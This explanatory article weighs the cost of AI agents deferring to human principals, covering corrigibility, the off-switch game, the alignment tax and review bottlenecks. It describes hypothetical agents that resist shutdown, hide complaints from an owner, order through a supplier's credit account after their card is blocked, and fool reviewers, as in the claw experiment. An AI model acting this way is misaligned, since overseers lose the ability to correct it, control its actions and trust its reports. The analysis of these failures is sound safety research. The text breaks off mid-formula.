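# Can AI agents that defer to people compete with agents that pursue goals on their own?

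## What separates an agent that defers from one that pursues its own goals?

An AI agent is a computer program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over several steps and chooses those steps itself. It may search the web, run code, send messages or spend money. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) compares existing definitions and identifies four properties that make up agency: autonomy (how far the system acts without outside direction), efficacy (its power to change its surroundings), goal complexity, and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can handle). Agents differ greatly in autonomy. Some must go back to a person for approval, clarification or correction, while others are given a broad goal and work on it for hours or weeks without asking. Waiting for answers takes time, which raises the worry that agents that defer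 to people will lose to agents that do not, in business, in war and in the long run.

Suppose the owner of a small online kitchenware shop hands purchasing to an AI agent, which picks suppliers, sets quantities and pays. One version of the agent buys routine stock alone but asks the owner before ordering from a new supplier, ordering more than twice the normal quantity, or spending more than £1,000 on an order. The other version runs on the same model with the same budget, but the owner has told it only to raise profit. One afternoon, a wholesaler the shop has never used offers 600 frying pans at 40% off until six o'clock. The first agent messages the owner and waits, while the second decides within seconds whether to buy. It is unclear which agent serves the shop better, because the pans may sell out in a week or turn out not to work on induction hobs.

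### Principals, mandates and check-ins

The owner is the principal of both agents, meaning the person or organisation whose instructions they act on and who may correct them. The word comes from economics. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe the principal-agent problem as arising when a principal delegates a task to an agent whose motivations differ from the principal's own. The agent may then put its own interests first or withhold information. The three researchers think most current AI agents arguably have no such hidden agenda, but they note that models have acted on one in controlled experiments. They add that an imperfectly specified objective can do similar damage without a hidden agenda.

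An agent's mandate is the goal and authority its principal gives it. A mandate is broad when it names an outcome ("raise profit") and leaves the means open. Principals do not always choose the breadth deliberately. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents goes wrong, points out that agents have to interpret vague instructions, which gives them more discretion over the task. An owner who types "sort out the stock for Christmas" has granted a broad mandate, perhaps without noticing.

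A check-in is one occasion on which an agent stops and waits for its principal's answer. An agent that emails a daily list of purchases and keeps buying without waiting for a reply has informed its principal but has not checked in. Tomašev and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy and how it is monitored as separate choices, so a principal can watch an agent continuously without ever making it wait.

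A deference-bound agent must return to its principal for approval or direction at set points or when unsure. An autonomous goal-pursuing agent acts on a goal over a long period without returning for approval, whether its principal gave it the goal or the goal is its own. Tallinn and Ngo explain in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, a handbook chapter on how people might deploy very general AI systems, that training can leave a system with a substitute goal, one that correlated with reward during training but later diverges from the intended goal. The shop's profit agent has a goal that its owner gave it. If training had instead left it pursuing large orders for their own sake, an outsider might not see the difference for months.

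Most agents fall somewhere between the two extremes, and delegation depth describes where. It is how much an agent may decide and do, including through other agents it directs, before it must return to its principal. Engineers who design security protocols for agents use the term more narrowly, for the length of a chain in which each agent passes authority to the next. *InterSAGE* (2026) checks each new link against a configured limit on "delegation depth", *Overlaying Governance* (2026) defines delegation that may pass along a chain up to a fixed length K, and *AIP* (2026) sets the default maximum at 3. A long chain can still leave agents little authority to act without a person. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that spend money, permits chains up to five deep, but it sends every request for review to the human at the top and does not let a parent agent approve for its sub-agent. By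 contrast, a single agent with a company credit card and no spending limit can do a lot without a person, even though it delegates to no other agent.

How much is delegated to an agent is also separate from how capable the agent is. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes that organisations first assess what an agent can do, then use that assessment as one input in deciding what it may do. The shop's two agents have the same abilities and differ only in their mandates.

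### Asking and accepting correction are different things

Agents differ in how often they check with their principal and in how they respond when the principal steps in to stop or change them. Researchers usually call the response they hope for corrigibility. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, including attempts to alter it or switch it off, and does not deceive or manipulate the people correcting it. They expected capable agents not to be corrigible by default. An agent that maximises some measure of success usually scores higher if it keeps running with its present goal, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown and to keep its goal from changing.

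To make the problem precise they imagined an agent with a shutdown button and listed five requirements for its goals. In plain words:

1. If the people in charge press the button, the agent shuts down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. The agent has an incentive to build other agents, or new versions of itself, only if those also obey shutdown commands.
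5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal goal as well as it can.

The second and third requirements guard against opposite mistakes. Suppose the shop's agent earns points for profit while it runs and a fixed number of points for shutting down on command. The agent scores higher by keeping the owner away from the button if the shutdown award is small, such as by hiding a bad month, and by alarming the owner into pressing it if the award is very large. The fourth requirement has a counterpart in present-day software management. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a failure in which someone terminates a supervising agent but the sub-agents it launched keep running, with no one monitoring or controlling them.

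Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five requirements. Researchers still use the list, and Nayebi (2026) restates it as the definition of corrigibility. Others define corrigibility differently. *Simplifying Corrigibility*, an online essay, argues that the second requirement alone is the core, that the first follows from it once a shutdown channel exists, and that the ban on building incorrigible agents belongs with the general problem of keeping an agent from drastic and irreversible acts. Max Harms instead builds the concept up from a long list of properties and proposes corrigibility as the only goal to give a potentially superintelligent AI. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) treat obedience as central and describe a corrigible agent as one that follows a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer.

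None of these definitions requires the agent to ask before it acts. The fifth requirement comes close to the opposite, since an agent that has received no correction is supposed to get on with its goal. Some writers do use the word more broadly and expect a corrigible agent to check before large or unfamiliar actions, but that adds a second property to the first, and it is the added one that makes people wait. An agent can ask often or rarely, and it can accept correction or resist it, which gives four combinations. In the shop they look like this:

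| | Accepts correction | Resists correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Asks often** | The agent asks before every unusual order. When the owner tells it to drop a supplier, it drops the supplier. | The agent asks before every unusual order but leaves customer complaints out of its messages, because the owner might replace it if she read them. |
| **Asks rarely** | The agent buys all month without a message. When the owner tells it to stop, or to clear old stock instead of raising profit, it does so at once and cancels what it still can. | The agent buys all month without a message. When the owner blocks its card, it goes on ordering through a supplier's credit account. |

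People are most likely to misjudge an agent that asks often but resists correction, because its frequent requests look like submission. Tallinn and Ngo describe a training experiment in which a person rewarded an AI system for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. The system learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the ball. It was far too simple to be resisting anyone, but the experiment shows that a reviewer can repeatedly give approval and be wrong about what they are approving.

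The agent that asks rarely and accepts correction matters most for competition, because it would avoid most of the waiting for people. The design is coherent, and parts of it already exist. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents on five levels by the role left to the user. At the fourth level, the agent turns to the user only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs an approval. At the fifth, it plans and executes everything alone, and the user has activity logs and an emergency off switch. Tallinn and Ngo propose something similar for much more capable systems. Their "aligned delegates" make and carry out decisions without human intervention, but only within the tasks people have given them, and they never take an action their principal has explicitly forbidden. Tallinn and Ngo call this last rule the principle of deference, although it requires the agent to obey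 a veto, not to seek permission.

Scales of autonomy tend to blur the difference between an agent that defers and one that pursues its own goals. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* has a top level at which full autonomy entails the loss of the principal's control. Depending on the scale, "fully autonomous" may therefore describe either an agent with a working off switch or one that nobody can stop.

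An off switch does nothing until somebody presses it. The owner who learns about 600 unsuitable pans on Friday can stop the next order but may not be able to return the last one, so for actions that no one can undo, accepting correction is a poor substitute for asking first. It is also hard to know whether an agent will accept correction. The owner can count how often it asks, but she sees whether it accepts correction only when she corrects it, and an agent clever enough to resist might comply with small corrections and resist a large one. Soares and colleagues similarly note that shutting down a simple program is straightforward but becomes difficult once an agent can consider disabling the button.

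### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the performance, money or time that developers and users give up to have a safe AI system instead of the best one built without regard for safety. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*. Yudkowsky had estimated a version of the tax in *aligning adds time*, a 2017 essay. He proposed that a careful project would need at least 50% more time than a project that cut every corner, or two years more, whichever was less. He argued mostly by analogy with space probes, surgery and secure operating systems, so the figure is best read as one person's expectation. One of the delays he listed applies directly to deference. If major events must go past a human, the human limits how fast the whole process can run.

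The common division of the alignment tax into three kinds comes from *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra computation needed to recover that ability, so a model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. A development tax is the money and effort spent on safety work. He roughly guessed that for InstructGPT, the 2022 model OpenAI trained to follow instructions, this was 5 to 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release, which he put at about nine months for GPT-3 and about three for later models.

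Much of the technical literature uses "tax" only for the first of the three. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe), the score on a general test suite before safety training minus the score after it. The difference can be small or negative. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) reports a small loss from prompting a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls some loss of general performance inevitable when developers fine-tune on safety data, and says the known remedies still leave a slight drawback. However, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that rewarding a model for each sound step of a mathematical solution gave better results than rewarding only the final answer. The paper considers this method safer too, but leaves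 open whether the better results would hold outside mathematics. The two findings concern different safety methods, so both can be right, but "inevitable" is too strong for alignment work in general.

The cost of deference is the part of the alignment tax that comes from check-ins and from accepting correction. Before-and-after test scores mostly don't capture it. The shop's asking agent and its profit agent would score the same on any test of the underlying model, and the difference appears only when the asking agent has to wait for the owner at half past five. Leike's third tax doesn't capture it either, because he counts days lost before release, whereas an agent that checks in loses minutes or hours on each job for as long as it works. An agent that is never corrected loses no time by being willing to accept correction, but theorists disagree about whether that willingness makes it weaker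 in some other way.

### What it means to compete

People who ask whether deferring agents can compete may mean any of three contests. One is over which agent gets the better result on a task for the same time and money. Tallinn and Ngo argue that once an AI system makes better strategic decisions than humans, it gains a speed advantage by not consulting them. They give high-frequency trading, where programs already act without waiting for people, as a limited example. While an owner still knows things about frying pans that the agent buying them does not, checking in takes time but may improve the order.

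Agents also compete to be chosen by buyers, employers or military commanders. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch so easily. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he noted that the products also differed in other ways. But customers do not always choose the model that scores best on tests. InstructGPT lost ground on some standard benchmarks, yet most of OpenAI's customers preferred it to untuned models of similar size. Human evaluators even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Buyers may also value control for its own sake, and could reasonably choose a slower agent to get it. The people surveyed in *What to Delegate,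 What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much work an agent should do, how closely a person should stay involved and who should hold authority over consequential decisions.

The last contest is over long-run influence, meaning which agents and principals end up with more of the money, positions and decisions. Tallinn and Ngo expect autonomous systems with broad goals to have incentives to steer human decisions towards outcomes that favour those goals, and they compare such systems to corporations that evade oversight. Their argument concerns systems that do not yet exist, and there is much less evidence for it than for claims based on benchmark scores or sales figures. Small differences could matter most in this contest, since an advantage that is trivial in one month's purchasing may compound over many years. The shop's owner might be content with an agent that asks her, yet find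 after a decade that most kitchenware is sold by shops whose agents never ask.

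## How much time does checking with a principal cost?

An agent that stops to ask its principal loses time waiting for the answer. The wait can be longer when other agents need the same person's attention, and the agent may run out of permitted work while that person is away. Simple arithmetic shows how large each loss can be and why it tends to grow as agents get faster.

### Waiting for an answer

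If a job takes T minutes of work and the agent checks in n times, waiting w minutes on average for each answer, the job lasts T + nw minutes. The agent then runs at T/(T + nw) of the speed it would reach without stopping. Suppose the kitchenware shop's agent needs 120 minutes to prepare a restocking order. If it asks the owner four questions and she takes 15 minutes to answer each, the order takes 180 minutes and the agent runs at 67% of full speed.

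If the owner switches to an agent that works ten times as fast but asks the same four questions, it does 12 minutes of work and still waits for 60, so it runs at 17% of full speed. She gets her order 2.5 times as fast, not ten times. Even an agent that worked instantly would need the 60 minutes, so she can't get her order more than three times as fast while the four waits remain. The slow agent that asks takes one and a half times as long as an equally fast agent that doesn't, but the fast agent that asks takes six times as long.

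Waiting for one answer can take longer than the rest of the order. If the owner misses a message at six in the evening and replies at nine the next morning, the agent waits 15 hours. The slow agent then takes 17 hours 45 minutes to finish its order, which is 11% of its full speed. The fast agent takes 15 hours 57 minutes, which is 1% of its full speed.

Long gaps of this sort are common in real use. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their everyday work. An agent took 4.3 minutes on average to complete a request. The gap before the developer's next message had a median of 1.4 minutes but a mean of 46.7 minutes, because one gap in a hundred lasted longer than 13.9 hours. Waiting for the developer took up 92.3% of session time, or 64.3% if each gap is capped at an hour. It would have taken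 up about 25% if every gap had lasted the median time.

Most of these gaps are probably not check-ins. The agent had often finished what the developer wanted, and the developer was reading the result, planning the next request or asleep. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that the median session, out of 35,037 coding-agent sessions, spent only 20% of its lifetime executing, but the pauses include waits for sub-agents and new instructions as well as for approval. The two studies show how long people take to come back to an agent, which is only a rough guide to how long they take to grant permission.

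The tenfold example assumes that the faster agent asks as often as the slower one, but a better model might need less help. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, the share of turns in which the agent stopped on its own initiative stayed roughly steady from January to September 2026. Users may have given their agents harder work over those months, which would hide any drop in questions per job of the same difficulty.

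How much a delay matters also depends on the competitor. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployed agents and found that only five had to respond in real time. In seven of the others, people reviewed the work on a relaxed schedule, and a delay of minutes was acceptable because the alternative could be days of human effort. The same delay is a disadvantage against an equally fast agent that never asks. Delays also matter more when there is a deadline. If the owner reads the message about the discounted frying pans at five past six, she has lost the whole offer, and in combat the deadline may be seconds away.

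### One person, many agents

The owner's time sets a second limit. Suppose she needs 3 minutes to read and answer each question, so every order takes 12 minutes of her time. The slow agent takes 180 minutes per order, so she could serve 15 such agents if she did nothing else. The fast agent takes 72 minutes, so she could serve only 6. In both cases, she can handle five orders an hour. Faster agents let her reach that limit with fewer agents, but they don't raise it. Six fast agents that never asked questions would complete 30 orders an hour.

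Both figures assume that no two questions arrive together. If questions come at random and vary in difficulty, a standard queueing formula puts the average wait before she starts reading a question at 3 × b/(1 − b) minutes, where b is the fraction of her time that she spends answering. The average wait is 3 minutes if she spends half her time answering and 27 minutes if she spends 90%. Adding agents therefore lengthens w for all of them.

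Three minutes is only an assumption, and some questions take much less. In the browsing experiments in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), human intervention took an average of 23.9 seconds for standard tasks and 13.8 seconds for free-form ones, compared with 93.1 and 71.7 seconds of agent work. The tasks were short and people worked on them with the agent, so they had little to catch up on. At 24 seconds a question, the shop's owner could handle about 37 orders an hour. If each question required her to read a new supplier's contract for 20 minutes, she could not finish even one in the time she has for questions each hour.

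The number of questions also varies between agents with similar accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%, so the first would use about a third more of its reviewers' time.

People also answer less carefully as requests pile up. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes this as "oversight saturation", in which repeated requests tire reviewers until they approve by reflex, and the problem can go unnoticed for a long time before anything fails. An owner who approves each request within two seconds can serve hundreds of agents, but she is no longer checking their orders.

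### Idle time

An agent can also be idle with no question pending, because it has finished its last instruction and is not allowed to start anything else. If d is the number of idle minutes per job, the agent runs at T/(T + nw + d) of full speed. Suppose the owner assigns one order each morning. The slow agent finishes after three hours and the fast one after 72 minutes, and both then wait until the next morning. Each still prepares only one order a day, so the extra speed gains her almost nothing. Over 24 hours, the slow agent works 8% of the time and the fast one less than 1%.

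The agent told to raise profit rarely has this problem. When it finishes an order, it can compare delivery prices, chase a late shipment or look for a cheaper source of saucepans. Its advantage comes from its broad mandate, and it would keep that advantage even over an agent whose owner answered every question instantly.

Standing instructions reduce idle time. The owner can leave a list of lower-priority jobs and a rule for what to do when she doesn't reply. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes something similar for whole applications, with a specification written in advance that sets out what the agents may do and the checkpoints at which they must pause for a person. The rule for silence is hard to choose. If silence means no, the agent loses the frying pans whenever the owner is busy, but if it means yes, she approves every message she hasn't read. The more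 situations her instructions cover, the closer she comes to granting the broad mandate she had decided against.

### Ways to reduce the cost

The table below compares several remedies using the same example. It assumes that each 15-minute wait consists of 12 minutes before the owner notices the message and 3 minutes for her to answer, and that she can approve a complete plan in 5 minutes.

| Arrangement | Slow agent (120 minutes of work) | Fast agent (12 minutes of work) | Orders the owner can handle per hour |
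|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate questions | 67% | 17% | 5 |
| Four questions in one message | 83% | 33% | 5 |
| Four questions, with work continuing during the waits | up to 100% | up to 20% | 5 |
| One plan approved at the start | 88% | 41% | 12 |

Batching the questions means the owner has to notice only one message, but she still has to give four answers, so her capacity hardly changes. Batching also requires the agent to know all its questions at once. If the answer about induction hobs determines which supplier to ask about next, the agent must either ask again later or send questions that may be pointless.

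*NeuDiff Agent* (2026) shows that a process can still be fast when it groups the user's decisions. The agent helps scientists analyse neutron-scattering data from crystals and groups the user's decisions at a few checkpoints. An analysis that took 435 minutes by hand took 86.5 minutes on average with one language model and 94.4 with another, including the user's time. The comparison was with manual work, so it doesn't measure how much faster the agent would have been without the checkpoints.

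The slow agent can avoid the whole delay by working on other parts of the job while it waits, because it has plenty to do. The fast agent has only 12 minutes of work to fill 60 minutes of waiting, so it gains very little unless it can switch to another job, where it will also have questions to ask.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. An agent that lacks a piece of information can search old records, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. In the model, an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, since the reply may come before the agent needs it. But early questions increase the demand on the person, who may end up answering questions that the agent could have answered for itself.

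Suppose an agent is trying to find out whether its owner needs pans for induction hobs. There is an even chance that her past orders contain the answer, and if they do, each search through them has a 50% chance of finding it. In the model of Wang and colleagues, the first search has a 25% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance, so the agent should soon stop searching and ask her.

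They also proved that no method that ranks questions by looking at each agent separately is optimal in every case, because the delay caused by answering one question depends on which others are waiting. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other because both need the same person. In 864 simulated cases, it reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by 18 to 31% on average, compared with three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that the agent knows how likely a search is to succeed, so the reduction would probably be smaller in a real office.

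Approving a plan instead of each step helps both the agent and the owner, and it is the only arrangement in the table that raises the number of orders she can handle. In exchange, she gives up control over whatever the plan left out. According to course slides from UT Austin, approving a plan and approving its result are two decisions, and people tend to skip the second. An owner who has approved "restock frying pans, budget £1,500" may still receive 600 pans that don't work on her customers' hobs.

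An agent can also make more attempts before it asks for help. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) tested an agent that called for human help after a set number of failures. On a difficult crafting task, raising that limit from one to three cut the share of human participation from nearly 30% to 10%. On an easier task, the success rate stayed at 100% until the limit rose above five. This works when failed attempts do little harm, but an agent that fails three times with a supplier's order form may have placed three wrong orders.

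A principal can also let the agent act first and correct it later. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a team whose agents wrote about a million lines of code, and calls human time and attention the team's "one truly scarce resource". The team kept few approvals that could block a change, reasoning that when agents produce far more than people can follow, corrections take little effort and waiting holds up a lot of work. That makes sense for code that somebody can revert in a minute, but it makes less sense for a payment or a signed contract.

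### Measurements from software teams

The best measurements of how human attention limits work come from software, because programmers keep detailed records of who wrote and reviewed what. Timing the work directly is harder. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, judged its own measurements of time per task unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. The larger studies count output instead of time.

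These studies concern people reviewing finished work, not people giving an agent permission to act. A programmer's agent can start a new task while the last one waits for review, but an agent waiting for permission has to stop that piece of work. None of the studies compares agents that ask permission with agents that don't. They measure how much work people can attend to as agents produce more, so they are mainly relevant to the second cost.

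In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared each developer's output before and after taking up AI tools, and accounted for general trends by using colleagues whose AI use had not changed as a comparison group.

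Output per active developer roughly doubled by the tenth month, though the researchers' main estimate of the gain from AI is more cautious, at about 1.5 times. Total pull requests reached 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice the load. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%.

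People commented less often in the reviews they still did. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but roughly doubled the number of approvals without comment. These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39 ≈ 1.7), only slightly faster than the number of reviewers, so the increase came mainly from adding reviewers.

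Careful review also slowed down. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review took more than about 63 hours from first edit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more changes skipped this kind of review. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would not detect slower damage such as code that nobody understands. He and colleagues studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and did not cap spending on it, and its developers chose when to start using it.

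The pattern also appears outside that company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and this rate held steady. The review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 points lower, although the gap vanished when the figures were weighted by contributor. For people running fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so part of the difference reflects who these people are.

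Review is one of several human stages between writing code and releasing a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, partly to keep hidden AI use out of the comparison group. Adopting every kind of tool, including agents that work unattended, raised commits (saved bundles of changes) by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%.

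They explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort, and AI output counts only to the extent that people review it. Their estimates imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the previous stage's output and further effort. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value well below 1 means that more code is a poor substitute for human effort. If a stage depends equally on incoming code and human work, and human work is held fixed, even unlimited code would raise the stage's output by only 26%, since (1 − 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26. The four 15-minute waits impose the same kind of limit on the shop's fast agent.

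The model fits the data, but Demirer and colleagues did not observe how long anyone spent on review. The gap between commits and releases could have other causes, and some of the extra code may have been less valuable. New apps became more common in most of the four software marketplaces they studied, yet total use of new apps did not rise in any of them, and the data cannot show whether the apps were poor or people were slow to find them. The 26% figure also depends on human effort staying fixed, but a firm can move people from writing code to reviewing it.

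## When is a check-in worth its cost?

A check-in is worthwhile when the principal's answer improves the outcome enough to justify the delay and the use of her time. She may stop a harmful action or give the agent information it lacks. Theorists have mostly studied the value of stopping harmful actions, while recent experiments with language models have mostly measured the value of supplying missing information.

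### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a single decision by a robot, their word for any AI agent. The robot is considering an action worth some amount U to a person. It aims to do what is best for her but is unsure what U is, whereas she knows. It has three options:

- It can act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it, and she gets U.
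- It can switch itself off, and she gets 0.
- It can defer, which means telling her what it plans to do and waiting. She then allows the action and gets U, or switches the robot off and gets 0.

If the person always judges correctly, the robot never does worse by deferring, because she allows the action only when it would benefit her. Deferring is strictly better than the other options whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if it is 99% confident that the action is good. A robot that is certain about U gains nothing by asking.

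Suppose the kitchenware shop's agent is considering an order that will make £10 with probability 0.8 and lose £30 with probability 0.2. If it orders without asking, the shop makes 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = £2 on average. A perfect reviewer would approve the good orders and stop the bad ones, so the average would be £8 if asking were free, as it is in the original game. Three minutes of the owner's time at £20 an hour costs £1, which leaves £7.

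In this game, deferring means both asking first and leaving the off switch connected. The robot cannot act immediately and still let the person stop it later, so the results concern the value of asking and don't show what an agent would lose by only accepting correction.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

If the owner mistakenly rejects a fraction e of good orders and approves the same fraction of bad ones, the average becomes 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 30 = 8 − 14e pounds. If she is wrong 5% of the time, the shop makes £7.30 before the cost of asking. Asking is better than acting alone until she is wrong 43% of the time, or 36% if each question costs £1. An owner who approves everything gets £2 minus the cost of asking, so she would do better to let the agent order without her.

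Some people should not be given an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show the child a big red one. They also model an adult who errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more erratic decisions. If β is £10, she approves about 73% of orders that would make £10, about 5% of those that would lose £30, and practically none that would lose £3,000.

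They derived a formula for the advantage of deferring over the robot's own best choice when its belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, π′ is how quickly that probability rises with U, E is the average over the robot's belief, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The advantage grows with the robot's uncertainty and with her ability to tell good actions from bad. It shrinks when she often overrules a robot that already has strong reason to expect a good or bad result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the bell curve and this pattern of human error as unrealistic in most cases. It solves the game for any belief and any pattern of error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

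A designer could make an agent ask more often by making it less sure of itself, but this would make the agent less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person benefited most when the robot's uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty gave the robot more reason to defer but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

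### Better agents and rarer errors

Suppose the owner switches to a better agent and only 1% of its orders go wrong. Ordering without asking now earns 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 30 = £9.60 on average. A perfect reviewer would raise that to £9.90, so no check-in that costs more than 30p is worth it. A reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time lowers the average to about £9.40, because she blocks more profit on good orders than she saves on bad ones. Even if her time were free, she would help only if she were wrong less than 3% of the time.

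The result reverses if a bad order loses £3,000, perhaps because it commits the shop to a year's contract. On average, ordering without asking then loses £20.10, while asking the reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time gains £7.90. Declining to order earns nothing, so asking is the best of the three options.

| Average result per order, before the cost of asking | Agent acts alone | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer wrong 5% of the time | Reviewer approves everything |
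|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of orders go wrong and lose £30 | £2.00 | £8.00 | £7.30 | £2.00 |
| 1% go wrong and lose £30 | £9.60 | £9.90 | £9.40 | £9.60 |
| 1% go wrong and lose £3,000 | −£20.10 | £9.90 | £7.90 | −£20.10 |

More generally, let q be the share of actions that would go wrong, L the loss from each, and G the gain from a good action. If a reviewer catches a fraction k of the bad actions and wrongly blocks a fraction r of the good ones, and each question costs c, asking beats acting alone when

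qkL > (1 − q)rG + c

The expected loss from errors does not change if errors become ten times rarer and ten times as costly. That could happen if a shop owner gives an agent access to the shop's bank account because it has been reliable. Its ordinary orders earn the same as before, but its worst mistake could lose much more money. Rare, severe errors can therefore keep check-ins worthwhile however good the agent becomes at routine work.

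The agent could instead ask only about orders that might be dangerous. Suppose the orders that could lose £3,000 all belong to a group the agent can identify in advance, such as orders that involve signing a contract, and this group makes up 5% of all orders. If the agent asks only about those, the shop makes about £8.30 per order after paying for the owner's time, compared with £6.90 if it asks about every order. This depends on recognising the dangerous orders, which is harder when nobody thought to write a rule covering the danger.

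The agent also needs an accurate estimate of its own error rate. With £30 losses and a reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time, asking helps only if more than about 1.7% of orders would otherwise go wrong. An agent that puts its error rate at 1% will expect asking to lose the shop about 20p per order on average, so it won't ask. If its true rate is 5%, not asking costs the shop 95p per order.

### Obeying mistaken orders

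Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, examined a related choice over many decisions. In their model, a person gives a robot an order at each step and sometimes orders the wrong thing. They compared a robot that always obeys with one that estimates the person's preferences from her orders so far and acts on that estimate, even if that means disobeying her.

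"Should Robots Be Obedient?" compares a robot that follows a person's orders with one that uses her orders to infer what she wants and acts on that. The paper proves that, with a correct model of the person, the best robot of the second type never does worse on average than the obedient one, and does better unless she is perfectly rational. To do better, it must sometimes disobey. When she makes more mistakes, this robot eventually gains more over the obedient one, but it learns more slowly because her orders reveal less about what she wants.

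The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the shop's agent considers only price and colour. The owner keeps ordering more expensive pans that work on induction hobs, but the agent treats her orders as mistakes and buys cheaper pans. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacked relevant features could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more often and still did better than one that always obeyed, so they recommend erring towards a model that is too detailed.

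Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeyed its first ten orders and checked, for each one, whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to do the same thing. If the actions often differed, the robot concluded that its model was probably wrong and kept obeying. The safeguard improved the robot's results when features were missing and didn't hurt them in the long run when none were. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but that designers should favour obedience while the robots' models remain unreliable.

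The same argument applies to checking in, since an agent that overrides an order and an agent that decides not to ask both rely on their own estimate of what the principal wants. But the simulations used invented preferences and one simple kind of human error. They show how an agent's judgement can become worse than obedience, but not how often this happens with real agents. The model also leaves out the main drawback of a check-in, the wait for an answer, because an agent obeying an order it already has doesn't need to wait.

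### How many actions to review

A principal with many actions to supervise may want to know what share to review. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a formula for the expected cost per action:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + ba)

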